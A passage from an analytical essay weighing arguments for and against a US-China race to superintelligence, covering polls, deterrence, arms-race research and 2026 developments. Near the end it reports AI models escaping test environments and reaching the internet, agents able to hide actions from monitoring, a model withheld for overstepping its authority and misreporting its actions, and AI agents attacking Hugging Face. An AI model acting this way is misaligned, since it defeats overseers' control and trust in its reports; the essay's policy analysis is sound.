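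Roussel and colleagues write that the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the Institute's result. The poll supports it only loosely, because it asked whether AI was dangerous, not whether anyone should stop developing it, and was conducted more than two years earlier. The Institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and two of the paper's authors work there. The 64 per cent figure may still be right, but these ties are a good reason to want a pollster with no position on the matter to ask the same question.

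A later Reuters/Ipsos poll, of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, covered more specific dangers. Seventy-seven per cent worried that AI could stir up political chaos, and 71 per cent that it would put too many people out of work permanently. Asked whether the government should ever use AI to choose the target of a military strike, 48 per cent said that it should not and 24 per cent that it should. Armed forces have already begun to use AI for this purpose, at least in part.

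People can say they are concerned about every threat on a pollster's list because they don't have to choose between them. A poll that gave each person 100 dollars to divide between preventing cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control would measure their priorities better. All the polls above took place before the Hugging Face attack, so they don't measure the public's reaction to it.

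Roussel and colleagues argue that experts, governments and the public all see the potential harm from losing control of AI as growing. They cite a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, signed by 30,000 people, and a May 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the new government safety institutes.

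The evidence for a steady rise in concern about AI is mixed. Petitions count only the people who agree with them. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and Britain dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute a month later. Repeating a question is the best way to detect a trend, and in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome each time. More people have certainly heard of the danger since 2016, but that doesn't mean that those who know about it think it more likely.

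### Why loss of control often comes lower on official lists

Cyber-attacks and chemical weapons have killed or harmed people, and officials can cite those cases when they ask for money. Loss of control, in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use, has never happened, so a minister who ranks it first has to rely on arguments and on incidents that ended without great damage. Putting cyber-attack first is easy to defend if the list ranks what a government should deal with this year, but much harder if it ranks threats by how much harm they could do.

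The way governments divide up their work has a similar effect. They have had agencies for cyber-defence and treaties on biological weapons for decades, but few have an office responsible for AI escaping control. Intelligence agencies mainly watch foreign states, terrorists and criminals, so they tend to see AI as something these enemies might use. The threats also differ politically, because a government can blame others for hacking and terrorism, whereas taking loss of control seriously might mean slowing down its own companies.

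Some incidents may also be recorded under the wrong heading, or under only one of two that apply. A police force that classifies crimes by method would file the intrusion at Hugging Face as hacking, while an investigator looking into its cause would call it a failure to control AI agents. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within months. Some experts consider this far-fetched, but such an event would also fit under both headings. If loss of control first appears as a series of strange cyber-attacks, official statistics could show cyber-attack becoming more important even though the underlying problem was control.

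The events of 2026 changed what leaders talk about. Some members of both parties in Congress now support an AI Kill Switch Act, including Representative Ted Lieu, who said that people "must be able to turn off all AI models and agents". It is harder to tell whether official priorities have changed, because every document in the table dates from before July 2026. The American threat assessment due in early 2027 will help show whether they have, particularly if it treats AI agents as a possible source of attacks as well as a tool for America's enemies.

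## The case for letting the race run

Most people who want the AI race to continue accept that AI carries risks, but they usually argue that holding back would be worse because a rival would carry on. In November 2026 CBS asked President Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He said the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", but he opposed any rules that would put the country in "a deep second position". "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

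Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), urging the United States to reach superintelligence before China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Pete Hegseth, in his AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, told the Pentagon to treat military AI as a race in which speed wins. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that falling behind in AI would almost certainly harm national security more than any specific problem in developing it.

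Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. The main rival is building very capable AI and will not stop.
2. The first country to get there gains a decisive advantage, or at least a large one.
3. The world is safer if democracies lead.
4. A country that is ahead can spend part of its lead on safety.
5. Competition brings medical, economic and defensive gains that delay would cost.

These people do not all want the same kind of race. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the work and guard its secrets closely, whereas Zuckerberg wants companies to release AI as widely as possible, including models that anyone can download. The last premise would be a reason to hurry even if the United States had no rival.

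### Whether China is racing, and whether it would stop

Whether China is racing now is a separate question from what it would do if the United States slowed down. China could be racing and still accept a halt that bound both sides, or it could have no plan to race and still refuse one.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, also doubt that China is racing. They do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and gain from policies that favour speed. In Axios' *Inside the AI race*, a sponsored interview, Meta's Joel Kaplan asked for policies that would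 help Meta build superintelligence, and said that the Chinese were "all in on AI and super intelligence" and would invest a trillion dollars by 2030.

Some of the claims about China are exaggerated. Zuckerberg writes that countries like China are adding at least a gigawatt of nuclear capacity every other week, which would come to 26 gigawatts a year. China's total nuclear capacity was about 60 gigawatts in 2025, after more than three decades of building. He is right that China is adding generating capacity very quickly, but most of it is solar and wind.

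There is also evidence that China is racing. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says that China "very much sees it as a race" and regards AI as a way to maximise power, according to MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal and promised to invest more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) already planned over three years. But Alibaba's ambitions may differ from the government's. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks that Beijing is more interested in using AI throughout the economy, and that it could gain much influence by making capable AI cheap and available everywhere. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits her view, because its main targets are for how widely people and businesses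 use AI.

Xi Jinping's statements leave China's intentions on AI unclear. *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that, after visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump said Xi had told him "the two countries are fighting for it". That is Trump's account of a private conversation. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that Xi has said publicly that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and has offered to share open-source AI with developing countries. A government that is behind has good reasons to call for sharing, whatever it hopes to do later.

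The United States has not regulated chip exports like a country convinced it is in a race for survival. The government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently tried to race. Supporters of the sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that in November 2026 the government moved the other way, introducing a licensing rule for advanced chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to stop China from using computing power abroad. Smuggling may have undermined the controls. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion.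 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

China is certainly competing in AI, but it is unclear whether its government is racing to superintelligence. This matters less to Trump's argument than it might seem, because China's best models trail the American ones by only a few months. China might therefore reach superintelligence soon after the United States even without trying to win a race.

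However, a follower's speed depends partly on having a leader to copy. Zuckerberg writes that companies copy innovations within months, and he defends distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a Chinese company needs four months to copy an American discovery but would need a year to make it unaided. If the Americans stopped, the company would catch up after four months but would take much longer to pull ahead. An American pause would therefore help China less than the present pace of Chinese progress suggests, at least if Chinese companies rely heavily on copying.

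Nobody has tested whether China would stop. Neither government has publicly offered to slow down if the other does. Xi's proposals are about sharing AI, and Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that his government would not allow "anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). Supporters of racing can point out that China agreed in 2015 not to steal American companies' secrets by hacking, and that by 2018 American officials were accusing it of breaking the agreement. That is a good reason not to rely on an unverified promise, but a weaker reason not to make an offer, since China's reply would give the United States some evidence about what China wants.

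### What the first to arrive would gain

Aschenbrenner compared superintelligence to the technology that won the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition lost a few hundred soldiers and Iraq lost tens of thousands. He attributed the difference to the coalition's technological lead of 20 or 30 years. He expected superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so that even a small lag in AI could leave a country's weapons hopelessly outdated.

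Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so the United States would need some protection against retaliation before it could impose its will on China. Some writers think superintelligence could provide this protection by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defence that stops every missile.

James Fearon replies that states could defeat such plans with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A state could build decoys, for example, or move its launchers at random. Only a few of its weapons would need to survive. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each launcher, this rises to 82 per cent, but no military planner could test the 99.9 per cent figure in advance. AI might also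 help the defender hide its weapons.

Fearon's reply is persuasive about a disarming strike, but there may be other ways to gain a decisive advantage. A superintelligent system might disable the enemy's command network, or make its owner's economy so large that other states had to accept its terms. Rendall and colleagues relay the suggestion that people speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how people could beat them. That is a reason not to rule out such an advantage, but it gives little reason to expect that one particular country would get it.

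The value of a lead also depends on how fast technology is moving. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that if AI keeps growing without an agreement to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely". At that pace, ten times the ordinary one, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a country would need to be two or three years ahead to match the gap that Aschenbrenner saw in the Gulf War. In an earlier interview with Bloomberg, reported by The Express Tribune, Zuckerberg said that a lead of five or ten years was not a reasonable goal, but that the United States could perhaps maintain one of six or eight months. At a hundred times the ordinary pace, three months would equal 25 years. Anyone who expects short leads to be decisive therefore has to expect extremely fast progress and explain how factories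 would turn the new designs into weapons in time.

Espionage could shorten a lead further, because China could skip most of the research by stealing the finished model. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted AI companies to adopt security strict enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. A thief would also need enough advanced chips to run many copies of the model, so export controls would still give the leader some advantage. But having to keep secrets for years makes the race harder to win than if the leader only had to finish first.

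Trump's phrase "a deep second position" suggests a more modest premise, that a country may suffer badly from being years behind in drones, hacking and targeting software even if nobody can gain a decisive advantage. This is much easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's claim, but it justifies less. It is a reason to stay close to the front, and it would be compatible with safety rules that delay American companies by a few months.

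### Whether a democracy's lead is safer

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could allow a dictatorship to last for ever. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and regimes have often fallen when those people refused. A ruler whose AI systems did all this work would need far fewer willing people. Rendall and colleagues call his fear reasonable, since superintelligence could make coercion and manipulation more effective.

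They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. A president who wanted to ignore an election would gain as much from obedient machines as a foreign ruler would. Supporters of an American lead can answer that courts, elections and a free press still restrain the US government. In March 2026, for example, a federal judge blocked one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, although an appeals court later upheld another. But courts rely on officials to obey their rulings, so this protection would weaken if AI replaced many of those officials.

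Someone could accept the argument about domestic dictators and still care who leads, because they might think an American monopoly dangerous and a Chinese one considerably worse. But if neither country need have a monopoly, the alternative to an American lead might be two rivals that restrain each other, or an agreement that neither will build superintelligence. People in other countries may also judge differently. Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and governments that must now ask Washington for a licence to use advanced chips may have some sympathy with him.

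Zuckerberg wants to counter the danger of concentrated power by giving everyone superintelligence. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading AI companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

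The lawyer example works because a court lets both sides argue before anything happens, but victims of a biological attack may already be ill when they learn of it. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so on a significant scale. He would put more effort into controlling the physical materials and developing treatments, and would change course if harmful cases began to appear. Waiting for such cases is sensible if the danger starts small, but the change would come too late if the first successful attack were very large.

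Zuckerberg's plan also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. If Meta publishes its best model, Chinese companies can download it the same day. Zuckerberg thinks the United States would still benefit, because people around the world would be using systems that encode democratic values. He may be right, but this kind of leadership would not put the United States months ahead or give it extra time to work on safety.

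### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of losing control was a reason to build a large lead, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Many people who share his fear want to slow down instead. He thought a country with a large lead could use part of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous time, when AI systems were rapidly improving one another, while a country only a few weeks ahead could not risk stopping.

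This is probably the best reason for someone worried about AI to support a race. But a larger lead does not always mean more time to make the system safe. Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence in 36 months and China in 42. The Americans would be six months ahead, and could take up to 42 months without losing first place. Now suppose they speed up and could finish in 24 months, while China, alarmed, could finish in 36. Their lead has doubled to twelve months, but the total time they can take has fallen from 42 months to 36.

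The deadline depends on when the rival arrives. Export controls can push that date back, so they fit Aschenbrenner's argument well. Removing safety rules for American companies cannot push it back, and may bring it forward if China responds by hurrying. Zuckerberg wants the United States to speed up and to slow its rivals, but only slowing them gives it more time.

Aschenbrenner could reply that twelve months of safety research at the end of the project might be worth more than several years at the beginning. Researchers learn little about superintelligence by studying today's chatbots. They might learn much more from systems close to the dangerous kind, which could also do some of the work themselves. If this is right, it makes sense to move quickly now and slowly later. But a government would still have to stop when its AI was improving fastest and each further month was likely to bring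 the largest gains over its rival. It would also have to trust systems whose alignment was in doubt to help with the research.

No government seems to have committed to using a lead in this way. The AI Action Plan does not specify how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down, or what its companies would then have to do. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump said winning would help address the risks, but he gave no details of the rules he might accept. His objection to "a deep second position" would in principle allow rules that narrowed the lead but kept the United States first. His November speech against controls suggests that he does not plan to adopt such rules.

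The Pentagon's strategy is even further from Aschenbrenner's idea. Hegseth thinks moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, and his memorandum set a goal of putting new models into service within 30 days of their public release. He could be right about software that schedules repairs but wrong about software that proposes targets, where mistakes kill people rather than waste money. Thirty days also leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves in military work.

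Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closer to describing a policy of competing while cooperating on precautions. On 10 November he said that the United States and China would compete but expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps might make AI safer without requiring either side to give up any lead it has, which is probably why both could agree to them.

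Zuckerberg accepts that American companies may sometimes get more than a few months ahead, and that taking more time to address new risks could then lead to safer solutions. But he warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's leadership. Chinese models are only a few months behind, so his exception for larger leads would rarely apply.

A government that wanted to use its lead to pause development would first have to know how large the lead was. Stanford researchers found that Anthropic's best model was 2.7 per cent ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor in March 2026, and that DeepSeek had briefly matched the top American model a year earlier. A gap in test scores is hard to convert into months, and it leaves out any models that companies have not released. The government might pause too late because it underestimated its lead, or be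 overtaken because it overestimated it.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the race and then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. The plan would require China not to attack while it was falling behind, and then either to give in to American pressure or to lose a conflict without doing the United States more harm than it could bear. They add that the plan depends on the winner caring about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

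### What delay would cost

The other premises treat speed as a way to beat a rival, but many supporters also think faster progress is good in itself. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, founded Biohub, a research organisation that has released AI models of cells and proteins. Zuckerberg writes that they had hoped to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century and now expect it much sooner. He also predicts faster economic growth, more small businesses and a personal tutor for everyone.

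Researchers outside the companies have high expectations too. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than half of respondents saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Delaying AI could lead to many deaths if it also delays medical treatments. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay in getting them would mean 6 million more deaths. Anyone who wants a pause has to take these deaths as seriously as those the pause would prevent. The same arithmetic can also support a pause. With 8 billion people alive, a year's delay that cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small or say how many treatments a year's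 delay would postpone, so these calculations show only that a pause could save either more or fewer lives than it loses.

Delay may do less harm than the headline suggests, because a discovery has to pass through many steps before it helps a patient. Zuckerberg himself wants the American drug regulator to test and approve treatments faster to keep up with AI. If laboratories already had more promising drugs than they could test, getting a model a month later might delay few treatments or none, though the delay would matter more if trials sped up as he hopes. Fearon makes a similar point about the economy, where even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

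Critics also deny that these benefits require a race. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute answered Zuckerberg's essay by calling for governments to pause advanced AI and pursue scientific breakthroughs "with controllable AI tools", Fortune (2026) reports. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports his view because it has helped biologists a great deal and cannot pursue goals of its own. But Zuckerberg expects future systems to spend weeks or months testing and refining hypotheses in every field, which requires something more like an AI agent. Aguirre and Zuckerberg could agree on AI's benefits so far and still disagree about how much of the remaining progress narrow tools could deliver.

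The defensive gains are easiest to see in cybersecurity. Zuckerberg thinks all computer systems would become safer if everyone had a superintelligent security expert. He proposes that companies give the government early versions of their models during training, so that it can repair important systems before the models are released. He also points out that Hugging Face used openly available models to deal with a break-in at the company. This is a fair example of AI helping a defender, though the attackers were also AI agents, from a company in the same race. His long-run prediction also depends on repairs reaching hospitals and small firms before attackers do, which better models alone will not guarantee.

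### Whether speed could steady relations between states

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that an AI race would make international relations more stable, though many scholars expect the opposite. In "Racing Toward Clarity", her contribution to the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND, she attributes much of the danger to uncertainty. While nobody knows what AGI can do or who will get it, governments may imagine the worst about each other and misjudge their own strength. Faster development would shorten that period. AI might also help leaders avoid some mistakes, since it could be less subject than people to emotion and other limits on judgement.

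The history of nuclear weapons gives her some support. Once both superpowers could clearly destroy each other, neither had much doubt about what a war would mean, and they avoided one. But it took them years to reach that position, and the Cuban missile crisis came 17 years after the first atomic bomb, when everyone knew what the weapons could do. A state that learned it was falling far behind a rival might also be more tempted to act than one that was unsure.

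AGI may also fail to bring the clarity that Kreps hopes for. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same model and reach different conclusions about the balance of power. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, a government that had worked out what its rival could do now would still have to ask what the rival would have in six months.

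Governments can also reduce uncertainty without going faster. The exchange of testing methods and the alert channel that Bessent described would give each side some of the information Kreps thinks they need. A supporter of her argument could reply that such talks cover only existing systems, whereas much of the fear is about what a rival might build next. Some of that fear would last until somebody built those systems, so the strength of her argument depends on whether the wait for them is more dangerous than their arrival.

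## The case against letting the race run

A country can be worse off for racing even if its rival is dangerous and superintelligence is within reach. Rendall and colleagues write that the country could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it was hurrying to build.

The risk of losing is the weakest of these reasons to stay out of the race. A country that does not race cannot win either, so the chance of losing matters only if racing makes a loss more likely or worse. Rendall and colleagues think it could, because China may start racing to superintelligence once it believes that the United States is doing so. Two of the three, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already made this argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warning that the belief in a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

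Opponents of the race also doubt that finishing first would bring a decisive advantage. If AI progress were measured in levels, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. A 15-level lead would be hard to gain, partly because the rival could steal the leader's model. On a separate five-level scale of cybersecurity, observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out the best-resourced state hackers. Without a decisive advantage, winning would be less attractive and losing less frightening, since a country that finished slightly behind could catch up.

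### The Manhattan Trap

Other critics accept that superintelligence would be decisive and argue that this is why nobody should race for it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that they think supporters of a race must make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. The title refers to proposals for an American programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

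Their main argument applies the first assumption to everyone involved. If superintelligence is decisive enough to be worth racing for, it is also decisive enough to give rivals a reason to attack the project before it is finished, and to be disastrous if it escapes control. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would see the project as a threat to its survival and have to act early, because by assumption it could do nothing once the system existed.

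Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States might avoid such an attack:

1. China has not realised what superintelligence could do. But then China is not racing, so the United States has no need to race either.
2. The United States hides its progress. This would be difficult, because China could watch its data centres, electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.
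3. China holds back because it expects to win. That requires a very close race, in which the United States would have no spare months to spend on safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal the American model, the American lead disappears, but if China cannot, it has more reason to attack.

The answer to the first condition seems too quick. The United States might race against a rival that does not yet understand superintelligence because it expects the rival to understand later. China might also fully understand the danger and still not attack, since an attack could bring nuclear war at once, whereas American domination would be only a future possibility. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might gamble on a limited cyber or conventional attack to destroy the American lead. They cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states that were behind regularly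 resorted to military conflict. But players in a game do not risk their own cities, so the game is weak evidence of what governments would do.

The argument about control concerns how bad losing it would be and how likely that is. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals would keep up or intervene in time if AI improved gradually. Methods of control that worked before the jump might fail after it, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. The claim about severity is hard to dispute if one accepts that the advantage is decisive, but the claim about likelihood depends on how well existing methods would carry over to much more capable systems, which nobody knows. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall probability of losing control.

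Their list of dangers matches that of Rendall and colleagues, except that it replaces losing the race with the risk that winning it could bring a dictatorship at home. To guard against a coup, the system would have to refuse illegal orders from its own operators, as soldiers should. Deciding which orders it should refuse would take public debate, and a fast, secret project would leave little opportunity for that.

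The trap applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Trump's worry about "a deep second position" does not depend on one, and a government can build better drones or cheaper models without threatening China's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore strong against Aschenbrenner's race but does not apply to much of the ordinary military and commercial competition.

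### How a race could lead to war

Uncertainty about which side is stronger could cause a war even if superintelligence would not be decisive. James Fearon argued in 1995 that two governments that agree on how a war would end could both gain by settling on similar terms without fighting, because war is costly. If each expects to win, they may find no terms that both will accept. AI makes it easier to misjudge a rival's strength, since governments cannot count its AI as they count its missiles. Rendall and colleagues add that hackers might have secretly broken into one side's systems before a confrontation, in which case that side would overestimate its own strength.

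A government may also fear being overtaken. Even if it knows that it is as strong as its rival today, it may prefer war now to being at the rival's mercy in two years. The rival can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. Many historians think that German leaders accepted the risk of war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to be too strong for them by about 1917. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a shift in power that would normally take decades might take months, and the state that was falling behind would have little time to find an alternative to war.

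A race would increase the existing danger of a war over Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and the United States arms it. An invasion or blockade could cut off American AI companies from their main supply of chips without an attack on American soil, so China might consider it less dangerous than bombing a data centre. American export controls could make this more tempting, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses if the factories stop. A war would still be extremely damaging for China, and its claim to the island is much older than the competition over AI.

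### What happened after earlier arms races

Political scientists have tried to measure whether arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre used, published the best-known result in 1979. He studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes in which the two sides had been in an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

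Critics soon found that the result depended heavily on how Wallace counted disputes. He had divided each world war into many disputes between pairs of countries, so one war could account for several of his 23 cases. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such cases and used a different measure of military build-ups. Only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides became wars, and most of the wars had not followed such a build-up. Later work by Susan Sample found that build-ups made escalation more likely before 1945 but found little sign of this afterwards, possibly because of nuclear weapons. The research is more divided than Katzke and Futerman suggest when they write that arms races can cause conflict and cite a 2005 study of rival states.

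Even a reliable correlation would not show that arms races cause wars. States often arm because they already expect to fight, so some wars that followed a race would have happened without it. Nuclear powers have also had too few arms races with each other for statistics to be much help in judging the risk of war between the United States and China.

Charles Glaser thinks arming can be the best choice for a state that wants only security when attack has the advantage over defence, when the state is declining and faces a rising rival, or when new technology makes the weapons in which it leads obsolete. Supporters of an AI race could claim that all three conditions apply to the United States. Whether attack will have the advantage is disputed, but American forces have a large lead in conventional weapons, and superintelligence might erase that lead.

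A preventive attack is also most tempting under the first two conditions. A declining state that believes whoever strikes first will win has a reason to arm, but also a reason to fight before it weakens further. Glaser's conditions may therefore justify arming without making a race safer.

### Whether anyone would attack a nuclear power's data centres

Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to a preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction until it is too late to act. An attack might also fail to stop the rival's programme. They cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival "from engaging in ostensibly harmless activity".

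History mostly supports this view. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. The threat of retaliation does not protect everything, however. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion, so it had much less to lose than a country at peace.

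The risk would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby. American and Chinese leaders might take a similar risk over AI. (Some writers would deliberately use the threat of sabotage to keep both countries from building superintelligence.)

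Defenders of the race can answer that deterrence has worked. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for decades without fighting each other directly. This is evidence that the annual risk of war is fairly low, but not that it is negligible. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding it in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Over 300 years, the same annual risk would make nuclear war about 95 per cent likely.

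Relying on deterrence also conflicts with one of the main arguments for racing, that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Deterrence works because each side can retaliate. If superintelligence would not change that, the winner could not gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power by destroying its deterrent. If superintelligence would change it, deterrence's past success offers little reassurance. Someone who only wants the United States to stay close to the front can consistently rely on deterrence, but Aschenbrenner's argument is harder to reconcile with it.

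### How racing affects safety work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by Carlsmith to explain how competition affects safety. Each developer has a safety range, the most capable AI it could build or use safely, and a capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built or used so far. Safety research extends the safety range, and ordinary AI research advances the frontier. A developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its safety range. Tests can show that the frontier is about to leave that range, but this helps only if the developer can stop. Competition makes stopping harder, so it also makes the tests less useful.

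A race also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Suppose a developer normally releases a new generation of models every 12 months. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have only six months to study each generation or use it for safety work. Hiring twice as many safety researchers might make up for this, but competition pushes companies to assign staff and chips to capability instead. Better AI tools might also speed up safety work, but they would speed up capability research as well.

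More alignment research would not remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five risks that could each kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that does what it is told, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. Only the first assumes that AI is misaligned. Addressing the other four requires laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time however good the AI becomes.

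Competitors in an AI race also have reason to keep their work secret, because secrecy stops rivals from copying useful ideas. But it leaves legislators and the public knowing less about systems that could affect everyone, and makes it harder for the United States and China to research safety together. This could hurt both countries, because neither would benefit if the other lost control of a superintelligent system.

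Finally, the least careful developer may decide how much risk everybody takes, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose a system is unsafe, and each of ten developers able to build it has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent. With only two developers, it is 19 per cent. A 2020 survey found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The smaller projects lack the chips to reach the frontier soon, so the lower figure may be closer to the present situation. The problem exists whenever several developers act independently, but a race makes it worse by rewarding whoever goes first.

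Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that governments might knowingly accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

### The dropped promise and the pauses of 2026

The companies' conduct in 2026 partly supports these fears. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Critics of the race predict this behavior, since a company in a close contest is the most likely to cut corners.

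Yet companies did pause that year while competing hard. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI halted part of its frontier training for two weeks in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. The company stopped training its most capable models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. That pause ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

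During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

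In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authority or telling users what it had done. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead and advertised its advantage over Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development.

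On 30 November Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that this stage of training will not begin before January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough. The company says it has already used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

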